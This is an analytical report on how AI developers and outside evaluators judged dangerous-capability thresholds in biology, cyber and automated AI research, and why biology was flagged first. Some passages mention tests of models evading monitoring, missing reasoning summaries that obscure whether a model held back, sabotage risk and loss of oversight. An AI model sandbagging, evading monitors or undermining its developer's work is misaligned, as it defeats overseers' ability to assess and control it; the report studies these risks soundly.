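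But progress may not yet have doubled in the sense the rule requires. METR compared the recent pace with an average, whereas Anthropic must also compare it with its fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI. If progress in that period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a measured speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Ord's adjustment would also reduce it.

The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic had already doubled its pace. The claim that a doubling was to be expected is much easier to defend, because Anthropic was close to the threshold on its own measure and was using a stronger model internally. METR had also found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, named the models it had in mind or said how much acceleration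 it expects from them.

### What Anthropic did next

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the rewritten policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". For this threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, which test whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them unilaterally.

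In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy, "in the coming weeks". It does not appear to have done so by early December.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei described the delay of at least six weeks as proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

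Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also called for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He proposed that a significantly more capable new model should not contribute to capability research for the first 60 to 90 days after training. Anthropic will begin with 14 days. Either waiting period would slow the feedback loop directly and give staff time to examine a model before it helped build the next one. But 14 days is a short time to find subtle faults, and the restriction ends even if progress is still accelerating.

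### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI assesses the same danger mainly by testing models on research tasks. A model reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on a research debugging test, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

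A score like Astra's on debugging tasks is easier to interpret than a trend across several models, and OpenAI can obtain it before a release. But debugging is only one part of research, so the score doesn't show how fast OpenAI itself is improving its models. Anthropic's pace could nearly double even though its models mostly assisted people, so a developer could speed up a great deal with a model that still fails some debugging tasks.

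OpenAI defines Critical, its higher level, partly by the rate of progress. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic declared its threshold met at an expected doubling of the rate of progress, so its announcement does not imply anything close to OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment.

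Google DeepMind's framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. In November 2025, a year before Anthropic's declaration, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level.

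## Where independent evaluators agreed and disagreed with developers

METR had eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data before it published its November findings. Few outside evaluators get comparable access; SecureBio, for example, had eight days with GPT-5.5.

Independent evaluations broadly support the order in which developers reported that their models were nearing danger thresholds. Evaluators have disagreed with developers about how much a model's abilities had grown, whether those abilities had reached a dangerous level, and whether the published evidence supported the developer's conclusion. Better tests can settle disagreements about ability, but those about thresholds need clearer definitions, and those about evidence need more disclosure.

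### The UK institute's dates

The broadest outside record is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers more than 30 systems. It came out on 18 December 2025 and draws on two years of testing, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI doesn't name the models or judge them against developers' thresholds, so readers can compare its findings with developers' flags only by date.

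| Domain | What the UK institute found | First developer flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Models beat PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in early 2024 and at troubleshooting in mid-2024 | May to August 2025 |
| Cyber | A model completed expert-level tasks for the first time in 2025 | Google's alert in spring 2025, OpenAI's High rating in February 2026 |
| Persuasion | Larger models were more persuasive, with no date for overtaking people | None |
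| Autonomous replication | Scores rose on simplified tests, but real-world success was still unlikely | None |
| Automated AI research | Models completed hour-long software tasks over 40% of the time by mid-2025 | November 2026 |

The institute's dates put biology ahead of cyber, as most of the developers' flags do. They also suggest that the biological flags came late. Models passed experts on the institute's troubleshooting questions about a year before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and OpenAI regards troubleshooting as a main obstacle for novices. But the experts answered only 44% of the biology questions correctly, so a model could beat them and still get half of them wrong. The institute also dates each result by the model's first release. It sometimes tested later versions of models released before 2025, so some of those dates may be too early.

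Biology's lead over cyber also depends on how capability is measured. The institute mostly compared answers to questions in biology, whereas in cyber it tested whether a model could complete a task. When it asked models to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), they could find the necessary sequences but struggled to complete the design. If the test is whether a model can finish expert work unaided, biology may not have been ahead of cyber in 2025.

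The institute also found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the model group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the rate. The institute also reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it gives no figures for a comparison group. Hong and colleagues did have a comparison group and found no clear benefit.

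### Biology: which abilities improved

OpenAI saw little sign that Astra was much better at biology than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's scores jumped, but OpenAI attributed most of the jump to more frequent refusals, which OpenAI counts as correct answers. SecureBio's results, which OpenAI published in the same system card, are more mixed.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
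| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | About 54% | 57.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

The GPT-5.5 scores come from a report by SecureBio (2026), and Sol's virology score from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Astra's virology score was the highest SecureBio had seen, but its World-Class Biology score fell by six points, or about six of the test's 96 questions. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, so the two models may not have been scored on the same ones, which can badly distort a comparison. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen questions but outscored GPT-5.5 because it did well on the few it answered.

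OpenAI and SecureBio agree fairly closely where they used the same questions. OpenAI ran 322 of SecureBio's virology questions itself and reported 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. Astra must therefore have refused about 7.3% of them. Leaving those out, as SecureBio does, gives

55.78 ÷ (1 − 0.0733) ≈ 60.2%,

which is within three points of SecureBio's 57.8%.

OpenAI and SecureBio differ more over biological design. OpenAI found little or no progress from Sol to Astra on most of its design tests. But according to SecureBio, the two versions of Astra it tested were the first models to generate designable proteins (structures that some real sequence should fold into) within its limits on time and computing power. A version of Astra without refusals was also better than Sol at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance across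 six tasks, compared with 69% for Sol.

Both sets of results could be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI mostly tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment, while SecureBio's tasks require extended computational work. Astra seems to have improved more at computational work than at prediction. OpenAI's four tests could miss this kind of progress, though it doesn't put Astra at Critical, since rebuilding a published tool falls far short of designing a new pathogen.

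They could also miss progress in coming up with research ideas. When SecureBio's experts gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those of an unpublished follow-up study. This is a single anecdote, but SecureBio concluded more generally that the model's habit of withholding practical detail probably reduced its usefulness to novices more than to experienced researchers. Concern about helping experienced researchers falls under OpenAI's Critical threshold rather than High. OpenAI has since held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to decide which obstacles its Critical tests should cover. The list now includes laboratory assistance and laboratory automation.

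### Cyber: what counts as hardened

Irregular and OpenAI agree that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in which a model must attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
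| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are not very accurate predictions, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The Elite challenges probably are harder, because Astra would fail all seven only about 3% of the time if it had the same 39% chance on each. But seven is a small sample, and a model able to solve a quarter of such challenges would still fail all seven about 13% of the time.

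Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular did not say whether Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold. That threshold requires success against hardened systems, so a Critical rating would be hard to justify on Irregular's evidence alone.

OpenAI's case therefore depends on its own tests of attacks on a browser and an operating system. Irregular also tested Astra against a browser, and Astra exploited a flaw in the JavaScript engine to run its own code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape. Astra did escape the sandbox in OpenAI's test. It also had web access in that test, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet.

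The remaining disagreement is mostly about wording. OpenAI's public summary describes the targets as "well-protected", which arguably covers an ordinary browser with all its usual defences. Irregular's term, "fully hardened", sounds stricter, but Irregular doesn't define it. Two developers could therefore agree on everything Astra did in the 86 successes and still reach different ratings.

It is just as hard to tell from Irregular's results whether Astra meets the threshold's other condition, a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. In CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage operations, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. But it averaged 52% on separate evasion challenges, against Sol's 51%, and an attacker who gets in but is then caught may not achieve much.

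OpenAI reached the more alarming conclusion, whereas evaluators usually worry that a company will play down its model's dangers. A Critical rating brings costly restrictions, although customers can also infer from it that the model is extremely capable.

### Automated research: a sound conclusion with a weak case

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest rating among its four categories of catastrophic risk. Nine months later, having rewritten its threshold for AI research, it declared the threshold met. The rating and the threshold measure different things, but METR had already found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning.

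METR agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

The survey had several faults. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported that none of the 16 employees expected this even if they had all put the chance at 40%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, which may have discouraged some from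 reporting concerns.

Five of the 16 people at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR pointed out in the original version of its review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their answers, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

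METR's more important objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction, for instance if models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments. This objection soon gained support, because by METR's estimate Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled by November without full automation.

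METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science. This is good evidence, but a record of public use isn't available on the day a model is released.

### Limits on what outsiders can see and say

Evaluators can test only what a developer gives them. OpenAI switched off GPT-5.5's biological content filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. OpenAI later supplied versions of Sol and Astra without refusals. The UK AI Security Institute says it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further for a task). Better supporting software alone raised one model's score on the institute's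 cyber tasks by nearly ten points.

Independent evaluators also have little time. In its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring, the UK institute could not complete the tasks that involve acting over many steps. OpenAI reported that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Without those summaries, it is harder for an evaluator to tell whether a model failed or held back.

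Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement for the May review, and Anthropic could remove sensitive details or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before it publishes a report, but does not let them hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, except where it notes otherwise. By contrast, readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic could not see much of the evidence METR found most informative.

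SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments but never accepts money that depends on the result. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Even unpaid evaluators depend on developers to invite them back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not.

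### Whether agreement counts as confirmation

A second opinion adds little if it repeats the errors of the first. Suppose two tests estimate the same ability, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors have correlation ρ. The average of the two has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ) ÷ 2.

If the errors are unrelated, the second test halves the variance. If ρ is 0.8, it removes only a tenth.

Biology is probably close to the second case. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that versions of SecureBio's virology test appeared in the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. When OpenAI and SecureBio get similar scores on the same questions, this confirms that OpenAI ran the test properly, but not that the test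 measures danger. SecureBio keeps some questions private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the ones it shares, which guards against leaked answers but not against testing the wrong obstacle.

Irregular's cyber results are better confirmation, because Irregular chose its own targets and an attack on a real product either works or fails. The results strongly support OpenAI's claim that Astra was a large advance on Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a replication of the browser and operating-system attacks, so the Critical rating is still based on OpenAI's own work.

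The UK institute wrote its own biology questions and is part of a government, so its dates are the most independent evidence that biology came first. But like the developers, it tested biology mainly with questions and cyber mainly with tasks. If models learn to answer expert questions before they can do expert work, both would have found that biology came first even if models were no closer to enabling a biological attack than a cyberattack.

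## Why biology was flagged before cyber and autonomy

OpenAI treated a model as High in biology nearly seven months before it treated one as High in cyber. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for biological weapons and still has no formal threshold for cyber. No developer has flagged a model for replication. A good explanation of biology's early lead should also account for two exceptions. Google DeepMind's first cyber alert came before its first biological one, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber but below Critical in biology.

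There are five main candidates, and each makes predictions that the record could contradict.

| Explanation | Predictions that could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Early models could advise people but could not act reliably for long, and advice is worth more in biology | Cyber results jump once models can work for hours, and novices with a model do better in the laboratory |
| A biological attack could be so much worse that developers flagged it on weaker evidence | Cyber flags rest on firmer evidence, and developers are most cautious about the worst biological threats |
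| Developers could test biology early, with written questions and expert scores | Developers lacked usable cyber tests in 2025 |
| Cyber harm is visible and defenders can use the same models, so there was less pressure to flag it | Developers are slow to restrict cyber abilities, and do not make the same argument about biology |
| Policy attention and staff went to biology first | A developer that invests early in cyber tests also flags cyber early |

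### Advice and sustained action

A novice who uses a model for laboratory advice still does the work, so the model only has to be right about the steps where the novice would otherwise get stuck. A model that attacks a network or copies itself has to get every step right, or notice its mistakes and recover.

Suppose a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. Working alone, with one attempt at each step, the model would finish the project about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But a person who can already do nine of the steps would get the help they need with the tenth 60% of the time. A model with patchy knowledge could therefore be dangerous in biology, by helping a person, long before models could hack or replicate unaided.

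In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set aside radiological and nuclear weapons for the time being because the main obstacle to making them is access to materials. It thought knowledge could do much more to speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons.

Before Anthropic activated ASL-3, biosecurity experts told the company that models would contribute mostly by assisting with long processes through repeated interactions, so biological help involves more than looking up single facts. A biological attack also takes many steps, but a person can carry the project from one step to the next, whereas a model that hacks or replicates autonomously has to do that itself.

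If this is right, cyber results should have jumped once models could work for hours, and they did. OpenAI's best reported score on its hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, with a model specialised for long programming tasks. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model succeeded in exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete one private simulation of a network attack.

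General improvement could have produced some of this increase. But in 2024 GPT-4o often began its attacks sensibly and then failed to change its approach, which suggests that models could start an attack before they could finish one.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits this explanation less well. If models were dangerous in biology because of their advice, novices with the leading models of summer 2025 should have done clearly better than novices with only the internet. They did not, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Even so, the contrast between advice and action explains cyber's delay better than it explains biology's early flags.

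Google's cyber alert came about as early as the biological flags. It concerned a threshold for cutting human attackers' costs, which a model could reach without completing an attack alone. The distinction between advice and action would predict an early alert for a threshold that counts assistance, but this is only one company's alert, and Google may simply have set it low.

The distinction also helps explain why cyber was the first domain to reach a second level. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology concerns novel threats and fully automated engineering, so a model can't reach it just by answering a novice's questions well. A model working on software can also try an attack, see that it failed and try again within minutes, while a biologist may wait days for a result. Persistence therefore probably helped models much more in cyber than in biology.

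### Unequal burdens of proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they act on uncertain evidence in biology because the stakes are so high. The logic is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous without safeguards, *L* the expected loss if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

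Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost 1 unit in either domain and that the loss would be 1,000 units in biology and 100 in cyber. A developer should then add safeguards once the probability of the loss reaches 0.1% in biology, but only once it reaches 1% in cyber.

There are good reasons to think *L* is larger in biology. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm in the United States. It argues that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological attack should be a high priority, because robust defences are hard to build and there may be little warning. It ranks chemical weapons lower, since an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to detect them. OpenAI warns in its framework that a new pathogen could kill millions of people, with "few available societal safeguards".

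An OpenAI representative quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) said the company's safeguards needed "near perfection", with people ready to catch any harmful use that the automated systems missed.

Safeguards are probably also more disruptive in cyber than in biology. The Frontier Model Forum points out that attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, so it is very difficult to tell from a request which of them is asking. Cyber safeguards therefore block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic expected its first biological classifiers to block harmless requests only within a narrow range of traffic. If cyber safeguards cause a loss of 5 units in the example above, the developer should wait until the probability of danger reaches 5%.

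If this is right, cyber flags should rest on firmer evidence than biological ones. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra did, because Astra had produced working attacks on real products. But developers also flagged cyber risks without waiting for proof. OpenAI's first High rating in cyber was precautionary, like its biological ones, and Google's cyber alert was only an early warning.

Anthropic's treatment of novel weapons is a tougher test of the idea that developers flag worse threats on weaker evidence. In May 2025, uncertainty about a less severe threat was enough for Anthropic to activate ASL-3. CB-2 covers worse attacks, so by this reasoning Anthropic should be willing to flag it on even weaker evidence. In June 2026, however, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without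 safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Something similar happened with automated research in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not done so, but it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, much like the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

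In both cases Anthropic was more cautious in its actions than in its declarations, since it had also broadened its biological safeguards for Mythos 5. A high potential loss seems to predict a developer's safeguards better than it predicts the developer's flags.

At the lower biological level, Anthropic has gone further: since releasing Opus 4, it has by default required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with similar or greater general abilities. It reserves its expensive uplift trials for weaker models, to find out whether they can do without those safeguards. Outsiders therefore learn nothing new about a strong new model's biological skills from the fact that it has the safeguards.

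### Which tests ran out first

Developers can flag only what they can assess, which is probably the best explanation of why replication never got a flag. OpenAI moved replication to a research list while working on better threat models and tests. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company tests only AI research for now, partly because that is "more tractable to assess".

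A shortage of cyber tests is a poor explanation of why biology was flagged before cyber. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 hacking challenges in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in cyber assessments. Six of them date from 2024, though one of those six measures general programming skill.

Biology seems to have been flagged before cyber because its tests stopped being reassuring sooner. By spring 2025, Anthropic considered the Virology Capabilities Test saturated. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one of Google's 13 hardest capture-the-flag challenges that spring, and GPT-5 failed most of OpenAI's hacking challenges in August. Developers could still cite those cyber results as evidence that a model was well short of the threshold.

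That stopped being true in cyber when OpenAI's results jumped in November 2025, and the company gave its first High rating in cyber the following February. The same reasoning fits Astra's biological assessment in September 2026. Astra met none of OpenAI's four indicative thresholds for Critical, and OpenAI did not flag it.

However, saturated tests don't always lead to a flag. Claude Mythos 5.1 did very well on Anthropic's automated tests of biological design, but Anthropic relied on expert judgement to conclude that it was below CB-2. Cyber tests can also be uninformative even when models haven't saturated them. A hacking challenge gives the model an explicit goal, the model may have seen the solution during training, and simulated networks often have no defenders. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear what combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed a cyber threshold.

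The biology tests became too easy for models before the cyber and autonomy tests did, partly because of what the tests measured. A model that gives good advice but can't persist at a task can do well on written biology questions and still struggle with hacking challenges.

### Defenders and visible harm

Developers might reasonably have felt less pressure to flag cyber risks early than biological ones. A model with strong cyber skills also gives defenders a better tool. Defenders can often patch a flaw or restore a system after an attack, and they may learn of attacks quickly enough to respond. Protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer than patching software.

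The companies' reasoning offers some support for this. The Frontier Model Forum says firms must weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess cyber risk, and Anthropic gives more priority to threats that come with little warning.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts part of this logic. It agrees that a developer has good reason to leave a harm out of its framework if society can deal with that harm after it starts, but warns that this approach may delay action until it is too late. The commentary was discussing persuasion, but both points also apply to cyber.

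However, companies make the argument about defenders in biology too, so wanting to help defenders evidently does not stop a company from flagging a danger. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* says the company can do most for biological security by giving trusted defenders advanced tools while it works on safeguards. In June 2025, before its first High rating, OpenAI was already planning to give vetted institutions fuller access to its models for work on diagnostics and countermeasures.

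The benefits of cyber abilities to defenders did not stop Anthropic from restricting a model because of those abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the company limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and according to *Overview*, Anthropic's policy did not require this. The benefits to defenders may therefore help explain why Anthropic handles cyber case by case, without a formal threshold, but they don't explain a delay in taking the danger seriously.

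Google's alert in spring 2025 also counts against the explanation. If visible harm and helpful defenders had removed the pressure to warn early, Google's first alert should not have been about cyber.

### Where the attention went

Staffing and research on biological risk began earlier than on cyber or autonomy. Anthropic's first work on misuse concerned biological weapons, and OpenAI and RAND both published biological uplift studies in January 2024. In October 2024 Anthropic described the deployment safeguards it was building for ASL-3, which it aimed particularly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seven months later, when it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, it had classifiers ready to use. A company without suitable safeguards has more reason to hesitate before flagging a model, since it would then have to delay the release.

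The Frontier Model Forum seems to have followed a similar order. Its February 2026 report on cyber links to briefs the Forum had already published on biological thresholds and on safeguards against biological misuse.

Google built a new set of tests for four skills used in real cyberattacks, while about 80% of its biological assessments were question-and-answer benchmarks, by Ho and Berg's count. It then raised its first alert in cyber. We would expect this if companies find danger first in the areas they test most thoroughly, although one company is not much evidence.

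OpenAI's record fits less well, because the company flagged biology first even though it had tracked cyber from the start. One of the two hypothetical scenarios in its 2023 framework described a model nearing Critical in cyber. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it promised to invest early in measurement and safeguards for its tracked categories, which included cyber.

Attention is also hard to separate from severity. Staff worked on biology early largely because they thought a biological attack could be catastrophic. If so, the early attention was one way that severity led to biology being flagged sooner, more than a rival explanation.

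### Holding the standard of evidence constant

Most of these explanations are compatible. Models became good at answering biology questions early, so the written tests soon stopped being reassuring. Developers had already begun building safeguards, and because the potential harm was so great, they added them without waiting for better studies. Cyber took longer mainly because models could not yet sustain an attack. There is much less evidence that cyber lacked tests, or that the benefits to defenders delayed its flags.

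Biology does not consistently come before cyber when both are held to the same standard of proof. If an early warning is enough, the order depends on the company, because OpenAI warned about biology in early 2025 while Google's first alert was about cyber. If a developer must show a working example, cyber came first, qualifying with Astra in September 2026, while biology had not qualified by November. The closest biology came to a demonstration was the laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit.

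Requiring a demonstration of danger would be reckless in biology, because a complete demonstration would mean making a weapon. But biology clearly comes first only under the intermediate standard, under which developers act because they can no longer rule out the danger.

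## Whether the thresholds are equally demanding

Some thresholds require more ability than others, so developers could flag domains in a misleading order even if they applied the same standard of evidence to each. OpenAI uses the labels High and Critical for biology, cyber and AI research. But a model can reach High in biology by advising a beginner, whereas OpenAI's examples of High in cyber are models that automate the attacker's work.

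### How a higher threshold can reverse the order

Suppose that a model's ability in some domain starts at *a*, grows by *g* points a month and has to reach a threshold *T*. The number of months until it crosses is

*t* = (*T* − *a*) ÷ *g*.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Domain | Start *a* | Monthly growth *g* | Threshold *T* | Months to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 40 | 2 | 70 | 15 |
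| Cyber, higher threshold | 20 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Cyber, same threshold as biology | 20 | 4 | 70 | 12.5 |

The developer flags biology five months before cyber if the cyber threshold is 100, but flags cyber first if it is 70, even though the models are the same. The order changes at a threshold of 80.

In this example, the models' cyber score overtakes their biology score in month 10, when both are 60. By month 15, when the developer flags biology, the models score 80 in cyber and 70 in biology. If the cyber threshold is 100, the developer doesn't flag cyber for another five months.

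Moving a threshold also shifts the date of the flag more where progress is slow. Raising both thresholds by ten points would delay the biological flag by five months and the cyber flag by two and a half.

Real progress isn't linear, but the lack of a common unit is a bigger problem. Doubling every cyber number in the table would double the cyber growth rate and leave the crossing times unchanged, so we can say when a model crosses each threshold without a common scale. But we can't say that 70 in biology is as demanding as 70 in cyber unless a point means the same thing in both, and developers publish no such scale. The example shows only that thresholds can reverse the order. Whether they did in practice depends on what the definitions require.

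### OpenAI's two levels in three domains

In OpenAI's general definitions, a High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind, "with no ready precedent". The detailed definitions for each domain have less in common.

| Level | Who uses the model | What the model must do itself | Target or product | Harm OpenAI has in mind |
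| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, High | A novice with basic technical training | Give meaningful help | Known biological or chemical threats | More frequent terrorist attacks |
| Biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Help the expert, or complete the whole engineering cycle | A highly dangerous new threat (or, with no human involved, a regulated one) | Millions of deaths |
| Cyber, High | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of flaws | Reasonably hardened targets, in the first example | More attacks of existing kinds |
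| Cyber, Critical | At most, someone who sets a broad goal | Everything | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets attacked in a new way | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |
| AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | Match a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's research | Early signs of accelerating progress |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | OpenAI, or nobody | Surpass human research scientists, or cut the time for a new model generation to a fifth | OpenAI's research | Loss of oversight, and possibly of control |

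*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that the High level in cyber is vague and that models might "massively boost humans" before they automate anything. OpenAI's definition could still cover such a model because it introduces its examples with the word "including", but both examples involve automation.

If OpenAI had worded the cyber level like the biological one, as meaningful help for novices with known attacks, it might have struggled to rule out High in spring 2025. By then, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 75 of the 76 easy challenges in Google's capture-the-flag tests. Those tests don't directly measure whether a model can coach a beginner through a crime, but the biological flags that summer also rested on proxies. If OpenAI had instead required automation for High in biology, it probably would not have flagged any model in biology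 even by November 2026. A model that completes the whole engineering cycle alone would count as Critical in biology, and OpenAI found that Astra did not reach that level.

The step from High to Critical also differs between domains. To reach Critical in cyber, a model has to do similar work against more targets with better defences. In biology, it has to help an expert make a new weapon, rather than help a novice make a known one, or else do everything itself. Improving at hacking therefore moves a model towards Critical in cyber, but giving novices better advice does not move it towards Critical in biology.

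However, the height of a threshold is easy to misjudge from its wording. The same critique said in 2025 that the Critical level in cyber "sounds extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing that level, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it.

The baselines also differ. For biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what the tools of 2021 offered, so it counts everything language models have added since then. For AI self-improvement, it compares researchers with their position in 2024, when they already had GPT-4. The cyber levels have no baseline year.

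Autonomous replication has the most restrictive definition, although it is only on OpenAI's research list. A model's abilities to survive, copy itself and acquire resources must together be enough to cause severe harm, without relying on abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. A model that hacked its way onto new machines would therefore count under cyber. Under this definition, OpenAI could flag almost no realistic replicator, even if it set a threshold for replication.

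### The nearest equivalents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw their first lines in different places from OpenAI.

| Domain | OpenAI, High | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Helps novices create known threats | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
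| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Gives each researcher the equivalent of a mid-career assistant | Doubles the pace of progress, or could replace all research staff | Has substantially accelerated progress (full automation of a team is a separate level) |

Anthropic's biological threshold, as written, is more demanding than OpenAI's, because a model reaches it only if it can help people deploy a weapon as well as make one. Yet Anthropic applied its safeguards eight weeks before OpenAI first treated a model as High. Each company's willingness to act on uncertain evidence probably mattered more than this difference in wording.

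The same thing happened in AI research. OpenAI's High threshold should be easier to reach than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's requires a model to be a good assistant to researchers, while Anthropic's requires the pace of progress to double. But Anthropic declared its threshold met two months after Astra scored below OpenAI's indicative threshold on a debugging test. Anthropic may have had better research models. It was also measuring something different and counting progress it expected but had not yet seen.

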